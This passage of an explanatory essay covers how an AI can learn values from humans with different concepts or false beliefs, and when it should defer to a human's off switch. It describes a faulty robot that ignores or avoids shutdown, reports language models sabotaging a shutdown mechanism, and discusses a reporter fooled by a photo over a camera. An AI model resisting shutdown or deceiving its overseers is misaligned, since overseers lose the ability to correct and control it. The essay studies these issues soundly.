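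Reddy and colleagues' method for inferring mistaken beliefs makes the opposite assumption, that she and the AI share the same states, and attributes every mismatch to her beliefs about the dynamics. An AI that allows for both kinds of mismatch needs evidence to tell them apart, such as examples of rooms she calls safe. If she and the AI agree on how safe rooms look, the sensor terms in de Blanc's formula also count against swapping the two states.

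de Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says that it is not computationally tractable for large ontologies. It also assumes that both models have the same actions and sensor readings. That is reasonable for one agent that changes its mind, but less so for a person and an AI with different senses.

### Concepts that any good model must contain

Some concepts may carry over whatever the AI's model looks like. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when this is certain. They consider two agents who make the same predictions about two observable quantities, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables. Two properties matter:

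- *Mediation*: once you know the latent variable, X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂.
- *Redundancy*: you could work out the latent variable from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

A variable with both properties is a *natural latent*. For two separate regions of a gas at equilibrium, temperature is approximately a natural latent. You can find the temperature by measuring either region, and once you know it, the detailed motion in one region gives you no further information about the motion in the other.

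Suppose the latent variables of both the human and the AI satisfy mediation. By the theorem, the human's variable is guaranteed to be a function of the AI's exactly when hers is a natural latent. If hers is natural, X₁ and X₂ each contain all the information in it. The AI's variable accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common, so it determines hers. Conversely, the AI might use X₁ or X₂ itself as its latent variable, since each satisfies mediation trivially. For her variable to be a function of the AI's in both cases, it has to be a function of X₁ alone and of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

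The result also holds approximately. In one example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then tosses it another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always has the same majority as the first. On average, it leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then implies that anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

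The biscuits can meet these conditions too. Suppose someone looks into the bag, shakes it thoroughly and looks again. If the biscuits are identical and never break, each look reveals their number, and the two arrangements have nothing else in common. The number is therefore a natural latent, and an AI that can explain the connection between the two looks must have the information to compute it, even if its model represents only particles. If the shaking breaks some biscuits, the second look may no longer reveal the original number, and the AI is no longer guaranteed to have that information. Breakage also makes the clump-counting map and the mass map give different results.

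The theorem shows that a translation exists, but the agents still have to find it by working out which words refer to which natural latents, as Wentworth and Lorell note. The theorem also applies only if the agents make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. It therefore covers a person who shares the AI's expectations but not its concepts. It may not cover a person with false beliefs about the dynamics, because she may expect different observations. The theorem can still apply if she is wrong about other things, as long as she and the AI make the same predictions about some pair of observations that involves the concept.

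### Learning values through the human's features

An AI can also learn from a person's judgements if it knows which features she thinks each behaviour has. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) develops this idea from the earlier analysis of evaluators who see only part of what an AI does. That analysis assumed that the evaluator has a probability distribution over whole sequences of states, which Lang and Forré find unrealistic. They assume instead that people think in terms of higher-level features.

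In their model, the human's *ontology* λ lists how strongly each feature ω is really present in a trajectory ξ, whether or not she could detect it. R(ω) is the value she places on that feature. The true value of the trajectory is

G(ξ) = Σ λ(ξ)(ω) R(ω),

summed over the features. She sees an observation o and forms a *feature belief* ε(o), which lists how strongly she thinks each feature is present. Her score for the observation is

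G_O(o) = Σ ε(o)(ω) R(ω).

A *human belief model* consists of the set of features, the ontology, the feature beliefs, and a set V of values for R that the AI considers possible. The AI knows this model and the human's scores, and has to infer G.

The AI can't detect a change to R that leaves all the human's scores the same. The *ambiguity* is the set of all changes to G that such undetectable changes to R would cause. If they never affect G, the belief model is *complete*, and the human's scores determine the true value of every trajectory. This holds whenever the true feature list of every trajectory is a weighted sum of feature lists that she believes for some observations, even if she is wrong about many of the observations.

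One of their examples concerns a person who evaluates computer code. Suppose she values a security vulnerability at −8, a syntax error at −2, simplicity at 1 and validity at 3. With the paper's feature beliefs, she gives these scores:

| Code block | Vulnerability | Syntax errors | Simplicity | Validity | Her score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
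| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Block 5 also contains a vulnerability, but she missed it. If the AI sees her scores only for blocks 2 to 5, it can't learn what she thinks of vulnerabilities, because she doesn't believe any of those blocks has one. It could even infer that she likes vulnerabilities.

Adding block 1 solves the problem. The AI learns from block 5 that she values validity at 3, from block 2 that she values a syntax error at −2, and from block 3 that she values simplicity at 1. It then learns from block 1 that she values a vulnerability at −8, so it can correct her score for block 5 from 3 to −5.

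An AI that assumed she had noticed everything would think that blocks 1 and 5 had the same features but different scores. The least-squares fit would value each of these blocks at −1 and a vulnerability at −4, half the real penalty. If she had missed the vulnerability in nine blocks out of ten, the inferred penalty would shrink to 0.8.

Prior knowledge of a person's values can replace some of the data. In another example, an AI learns which stories a child enjoys from her reactions to four of them. If it already knows that her values for scariness and moral lessons are equal and opposite, three stories are enough.

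### Using a model that covers hers

In practice, the AI won't know the person's exact features. Lang and Forré show that it can sometimes use a different belief model if that model *covers* hers, meaning that for every set of values she might have, it contains a set of values that produces the same scores and the same true values. If the covering model is also complete, any values in it that reproduce her scores give the correct G. The AI therefore needs a model rich enough to express her values, but not so rich that her scores no longer determine G.

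One belief model covers another exactly when there is a *morphism* between them, a linear map that translates the covered model's values into the covering model's without changing scores or true values. A sufficient condition for this is a linear translation Ψ from the AI's features to hers, with

Ψ(λ̂(ξ)) = λ(ξ) and Ψ(ε̂(o)) = ε(o)

for every trajectory and observation. The hats mark the AI's versions. The first equation says that her real features are weighted sums of the AI's. The second says that the same weights turn the AI's account of what she believes into her actual beliefs.

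The main example is a robot hand and a button on a 2 × 2 grid. The AI distinguishes all 16 combinations of positions, but the person cares only about whether the hand is over the button, next to it or diagonally across from it. She watches from below, so she can't tell some arrangements from their mirror images. In both models, she may value pressing the button but not moving the hand.

A model with all 16 combinations covers hers but is ambiguous because it allows a reward of 1 for pressing in one arrangement and −1 for pressing in its mirror image, and these cancel in everything she sees. The ambiguity vanishes if the AI considers only rewards that are equal for rotated and mirrored arrangements, that is, rewards of the form r(c(x)), where c maps the 16 combinations to her three. An AI that knows which differences she ignores can therefore infer her values correctly even though she never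 sees the whole scene.

### Building the translation from a neural network

For realistic tasks, nobody can write out such a list of features. Lang and Forré suggest taking them from a foundation model, a large neural network such as the ones behind chatbots:

1. Feed the network each observation in a way that makes its internal activations represent what the person would believe. These activations are ε̂(o).
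2. Find the weights on the activations that best predict her scores.
3. Feed the network the full trajectory to get λ̂(ξ), and apply the same weights to estimate the true value.

The proposal relies on evidence that neural networks represent many human concepts linearly. *Sparse autoencoders*, for example, map a network's activations to features that people can interpret, much as Ψ would. The network also has to be capable enough to detect the features that matter.

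Lang and Forré consider the first step the most speculative. If the person only lacks information, they would give the network the same limited observations she has. If she has the information but doesn't understand it, they suggest prompting or fine-tuning the network to think like a human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. But a network that imitates her in its output may still represent the truth internally. They cite work in which researchers could sometimes tell from a network's activations whether a statement was true, even when the network's output was false. In the code example, the activations for block 5 might encode the vulnerability she missed. The AI would then underestimate the penalty, as it would if it assumed she noticed everything.

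The paper supports the proposal with theorems and small worked examples. Lang and Forré leave experiments to future work, even tests on simulated people whose beliefs are known.

Another approach is to make the AI answer questions in the human's terms. Lang and Forré cite *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* by Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) as an example of research on a "reporter" that people can query for specific information. If the woman asks how many biscuits are in the bag, the intended reporter applies the map c to the AI's state and reads off the number. But training could instead produce a reporter that predicts what her camera will show and reports what she would conclude from the picture. This reporter needs a model of her and her camera, but not the map c, so it might be simpler to learn.

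The two reporters give the same answers whenever the picture is accurate, so training on such cases can't distinguish between them. Suppose the bag is equally likely to hold two biscuits or none, and she thinks that if the bag is empty, there is a 1 per cent chance that a photograph of two biscuits covers the lens. When she sees two biscuits, she is 99 per cent sure they are there. An AI that maximised the number of biscuits reported by the second reporter would value an empty bag with the photograph over the lens at 1.98 biscuits, almost as much as a full one.

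Small changes to the situation might expose the second reporter. If the photograph slipped and showed its edge, the second reporter's answer would drop from nearly two biscuits to almost none, although the bag had been empty all along, while the intended reporter's answer would stay at zero. A designer could look for such sudden jumps, but would first need to define which of the AI's states are close to each other, and this is hard to do for the internal states of a neural network.

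## Whose model should decide when the two conflict?

Most of the methods described so far treat the AI's model as the true one. An AI whose model had the two switches reversed would apply them just as confidently, and would override, steer or "correct" a person who was right. If neither party can be sure whose model is right, they need some way to decide which one to act on.

### The off-switch game

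*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a very simple version of this choice. An AI has a plan worth U to the human, but it isn't sure what U is. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing her off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the plan and wait for her to allow it or switch the AI off. Both parties want the result that is best for her.

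If she allows the plan exactly when U is positive, waiting is never worse than the other options, and it is better if the AI thinks U could be either positive or negative. The AI learns the sign of U from her decision, and this information is worth more when the AI is less certain. If the AI's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, waiting adds 0.08 to the expected result. With a standard deviation of 2, it adds 0.40.

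Real people make mistakes. Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows a plan worth U. If the AI's belief about U is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the next best option is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C),

where C is the event that she overrules the AI's best guess. The second term is what the AI would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. The first term is large when she is much more likely to allow better plans. If she is on average less likely to allow a plan the better it is, Δ is negative and the AI should never wait. The person with the switches reversed fits this description, because she would veto the press that leads to the state she wants. So a human who counts as rational in this game must also have correct beliefs about what the plan will do.

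Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. Because the car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't, giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends their analysis to any beliefs the AI might have and any pattern of human error, and shows that the AI's choice depends on only five statistics.

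### Confidence and accuracy

The trade-off is easiest to see when a plan is worth either 1 or −1. Let p be the AI's probability that the plan is good, and let q be the probability that the human judges a plan correctly. If the AI acts, it expects

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

If it waits, she allows a good plan with probability q and a bad one with probability 1 − q, so it expects

pq − (1 − p)(1 − q) = p + q − 1.

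Waiting is worth q − p more than acting at once, so an AI that thinks the plan is probably good waits only if the human's accuracy, q, exceeds its own confidence, p. An AI that thinks the plan is probably bad would otherwise switch itself off, so it waits only if q exceeds 1 − p, its confidence that the plan is bad.

Suppose p is 0.9 and q is 0.8. The AI calculates that acting is worth 0.8 and waiting 0.7, so it acts. If only half of such plans are in fact good, acting is worth 0 and waiting 0.3. The AI has then ignored a human who would have helped, and it could not have detected this mistake from its own calculation.

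The AI could allow for a probability r that its model is worthless. If its plans would then be good half the time, its overall confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.9 − 0.4r. It should wait if r is above one quarter, which puts its confidence below 0.8.

Overconfidence can also distort the AI's estimate of the human. If half of the plans are good and she is right 80 per cent of the time, she approves half of them. An AI that believes 90 per cent are good expects her to approve a share 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q), where q is the probability that she judges a plan correctly. Because she approves only half, it concludes that q is 0.5, which is no better than chance. It now values waiting at only 0.4, and the more it watches her, the surer it becomes that it should ignore her. It would need to see how the plans turned out to discover the error.

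In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human did best when the AI's uncertainty matched its evidence. Extra uncertainty made the AI defer more but also made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. Making the AI doubt everything is therefore not a good solution.

### When each party knows something different

Even an AI that knew the human's goals exactly could need an off switch, because she might know a fact about the world that it doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* gives both parties private information. In its main example, a human wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of the operating system, and the AI knows whether the code for the job is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

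| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks first, the human does best to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, and the average result is 1. But both answers are wrong for legacy code, so the AI does better by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code. This raises the average to 1.75, the best the pair can do without talking, even though the human is perfectly rational and they have the same goal. If the AI could tell her which type of code it had, she could make every decision correctly, and the average would be 2.

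More generally, if one party's observations reveal everything about the state that the other's do, that party can make all the decisions without any loss. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the AI ask her less often. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the human at first sees only the first digit, and the AI always asks. When she can see the whole version number, she approves code on version 1.1 because it is worth running there on average. This is a mistake for one type of code, so the AI now runs that type without asking. The average result rises from 1 to 1.33.

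These results assume that both parties start with the same prior, and the paper leaves different priors to future work. If their priors differed, the human could see everything the AI sees and still draw a conclusion the AI considers wrong, so knowing which of them has better information would no longer be enough to determine who should decide.

### Obedience when the AI's model leaves something out

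*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at each step and can follow it or do something else. The robot treats the orders as evidence about what the human wants. If its model is correct, the best robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and it obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. If the human makes mistakes, the robot can learn her goals from many orders and then ignore the orders that don't serve them.

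The result can reverse if the robot's model lacks a feature that she cares about. Suppose the robot can take routes of 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and time is the only feature in its model. She orders the 20-minute route because it has no stairs. If the robot thinks she likes short journeys, it takes the 10-minute route. If it thinks she likes long ones, it takes the 30-minute route. It disobeys in both cases, because under its model the 20-minute route is a best choice only if she doesn't care about time at all.

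In simulations with ten possible actions, robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than they needed to be, but still did better than the robot that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features in the model rather than too few.

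They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether the preferences that best explain the order would have led it to do the same thing. A robot with the right features should nearly always pass, so a robot that often fails keeps obeying. In the simulations, the test improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them otherwise. The robot would fail this test on the order for the 20-minute route.

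### A veto that doesn't rely on the AI's model

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a faulty robot that passes the test. Its model treats a better action and a worse one as the same action. The robot sees the human choose "the action" every time and predicts this perfectly, but when it takes over, it always performs the worse one. If the better action is to shut down, the robot will ignore every instruction to do so.

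Carey's main example concerns a programming error. A safe action is worth 1, and a risky one is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows which. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function, so it thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. It takes the risky action whatever she says, because it can learn from her orders only which of those two values is right, and both are greater than 1. In 5 per cent of cases, the robot has the error and the risky action is worth −50, which contributes −2.5 to the average. The other cases can't yield more than 2, so the average is negative whatever she does.

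An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey it, because the same error affects that decision. If the programmers hard-code the robot to shut down on command, the human can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it starts on the risky one. A working robot then earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9.

This works only while the robot can't avoid the switch. If the faulty robot can take a route on which nobody can shut it down, it will. Carey finds that simple remedies also fail. A robot that gets a large reward for shutting down will shut down when it should be working. A robot that gets the same reward for shutting down as for continuing will still avoid the switch if doing so brings any small benefit. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module that programmers can verify separately, and that the rest of the system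 should have no incentive to disable it.

The problem also arises in practice. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) cites an experiment in which language models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. The paper proposes that a shutdown instruction should take absolute priority over the task, so that no amount of success can make up for disobeying it. Under such a rule, this one decision would not depend on comparing p and q.

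### Deciding whether to delegate

In the off-switch game, the AI chooses whether to involve the human. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) considers the human's earlier decision about whether to give the AI a task at all when she is unsure what it believes and values.

Suppose first that they have the same values. She should be willing to delegate every possible decision exactly when she *totally trusts* the AI, which means that

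E_H[X | E_A(X) ≥ t] ≥ t

for every quantity X and every number t. E_H and E_A are the human's and the AI's expectations. In words, if she learned that the AI expected a quantity to be at least t, she would expect that too. If their values may differ, the requirement is stricter. Roughly, on learning exactly what the AI believes and values, she would have to agree with it about which of any two actions is better.

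Few people could trust an AI this much, but they can delegate particular kinds of decision on weaker grounds. Suppose an AI gives rain a probability of 0.6 whenever it is going to rain and 0.4 whenever it isn't. A person who starts at 0.5 never does worse by letting this AI choose her bets on rain than by relying on her own estimate. She would do better still to ask for its probability and place the bets herself, since she knows that 0.6 means certain rain. At 0.6, the AI would turn down a bet that wins 0.1 if it rains and loses 0.9 if it doesn't, but she would take it.

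A biased expert is worth using only if his knowledge outweighs his bias. In one of the paper's examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. If she opens it, she gets 2 on average. Bob can rule out one of the wrong values before he decides, but he is equally likely to overvalue opening the box by 4 or undervalue it by 3. If Bob decides, she gets 1.92 on average, slightly less than if she opens the box herself. She would get 2.33 if he were unbiased.

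In another example, the box contains −400, 25, 100 or 225, and Alice would leave it shut. Bob is more cautious about money than she is, but he can again rule out one value, and his decisions earn her 22.9 on average. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that she should delegate even if he charges 50. But by their own list of outcomes, she would lose money on average at that price, so he is worth hiring only for a smaller fee.

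An agent can also be worth using because it has access to better opportunities. But all these calculations use the principal's own probabilities, so a person who is sure she has the switches the right way round will see no reason to delegate to an AI that contradicts her, even if the AI is right.

### The unsafe bridge

John Stuart Mill discusses a similar problem in *On Liberty* (1859). A man is about to step onto a bridge known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thinks anyone may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty means doing what one desires, and "he does not desire to fall into the river". The rescuer overrides a factual mistake to serve the man's aims. Stopping someone who knew the bridge was unsafe and wanted to cross anyway would be different.

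However, Mill adds that if the bridge might collapse but is not certain to, only the man can judge whether his reasons justify the risk. Others should warn him and leave the choice to him, unless he is a child, delirious or too absorbed to think.

The more certain the danger, the less a rescuer needs to know about the walker's goals. Suppose a fall is worth −20 to the walker. If crossing safely is worth 1 to him, he should turn back when the chance of collapse is above 1 in 21. If he is a doctor on the way to a patient and crossing is worth 20, he should cross at any chance below one half. At a risk of one in five, the doctor should cross and the other walker shouldn't, so a rescuer who knows the exact risk still can't tell whether a walker should cross without knowing his goal. If the bridge is certain to collapse, both should turn back.

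Philosophers distinguish *soft paternalism*, which allows interference only to make sure that a person is acting voluntarily and knows the facts, from *hard paternalism*, which also allows interference with voluntary, informed choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy varies Mill's example of a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If he speaks only Japanese and nobody can warn him, a soft paternalist would hold him back. *Mill versus Paternalism* (Arneson, 1980) describes a similar rule from Joel Feinberg, under which the state may prevent people from harming themselves only if their conduct is substantially nonvoluntary or if a temporary intervention is needed. By contrast, Gerald Dworkin argues that interference for people's own good is justified in a significant range of cases.

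In the room with two switches, a soft paternalist AI could lock the switches while it told the person what each one does. If she still wanted to press the right-hand one, the AI would unlock them.

Mill's argument applies to an AI only under further conditions. He assumes that someone has established that the bridge is unsafe, whereas an AI may have only its own model's prediction. He also assumes that the man doesn't want to fall. An AI that infers aims from behaviour could mistake an unusual aim for a false belief, and override the person's aim while believing that it was correcting a factual error.

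### Her beliefs or the AI's

The disagreement can be expressed in a standard formula from decision theory. If a person's choices meet certain conditions, she acts as if she valued each action x at

V(x) = Σ p(s) u(x(s)),

where p(s) is the probability she gives to state s of the world, and u is how much she likes the outcome x(s) that the action has in that state. An AI can try to maximise V as it stands, or it can keep her u and replace her p with its own probabilities.

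Benavoli and colleagues take the first approach. Their robot learns V from the human's choices without separating her beliefs from her tastes. They prove that the robot always remains under the supervision of a rational human, and that it can remain under the supervision of a human with limited rationality only if it models its own uncertainty about V. But V includes her false beliefs, so this robot would press the wrong switch for the person who has the switches reversed.

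There are still good reasons to act on the human's beliefs. The AI then doesn't have to separate her beliefs from her goals. She may know something that it doesn't, and she can learn from the results of decisions based on her own reasoning. If many people use the same AI, an error in its model could harm all of them in the same way, whereas their own errors would vary.

The case for using the AI's probabilities is that the human wants the outcome, and her beliefs are only a means to it. Few patients would want a doctor to base treatment on the patient's own theory of disease. This argument is strong when the AI's accuracy has been tested against real outcomes in similar situations and the human's goal is clear. It is weak when the AI's only evidence that she is wrong is that she disagrees with it.

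### Acting only where both approve

A third option is to act only when both the human and the AI approve. Suppose half of all plans are good, a good plan is worth 1, and a bad one costs either 1 or 10. The human judges 80 per cent of plans correctly, and the AI judges either 90 or 50 per cent correctly. If they make their errors independently, the average results are:

| Who must approve | AI 90% accurate, bad plan costs 1 | AI 90% accurate, bad plan costs 10 | AI 50% accurate, bad plan costs 1 | AI 50% accurate, bad plan costs 10 |
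|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 0.40 | −0.05 | 0.00 | −2.25 |
| human only | 0.30 | −0.60 | 0.30 | −0.60 |
| both | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.15 | −0.30 |

The more accurate party should decide alone when mistakes do little harm, but when they do a lot of harm, joint approval is the best of the three rules, whether or not the AI is as accurate as it thinks. With the accurate AI, joint approval is better than leaving the decision to the AI if the loss from a bad plan is more than 2.25. The advantage of joint approval shrinks if the human and the AI tend to make the same mistakes, as they might if she relied on the AI for her information.

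Another advantage of joint approval is that the human and the AI don't have to agree on whose model is more reliable, as long as they have the same goal and one of the models is right. Let w be the probability that the human's model is right. The expected value of a plan is then w times its value in her model plus (1 − w) times its value in the AI's, so a plan that beats the alternative in both models beats it for every w. If both models are wrong, the plan could still be worse than the alternative.

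Requiring an option to be better in both models before the AI departs from the human's choice can miss opportunities. In the earlier car example, the driver thinks the slow lane is best, so no other lane beats it in both models. The car would stay in the slow lane even if the AI is right that the slow lane is worth 5 and the fast lane is worth 10.

The rule also needs a safe default for when the human and the AI disagree. On Mill's bridge, the man hasn't agreed to let anyone seize him, so a rule that required his consent to being stopped would let him walk into the river. If crossing needs joint approval instead, the AI can hold him back, but it then has a veto over his own actions. Feinberg's rule suggests that this veto should last only until he has heard the warning. The human's veto over the AI's plans needs no such time limit, because it is meant to protect her when the AI's model is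 wrong and the AI can't tell.
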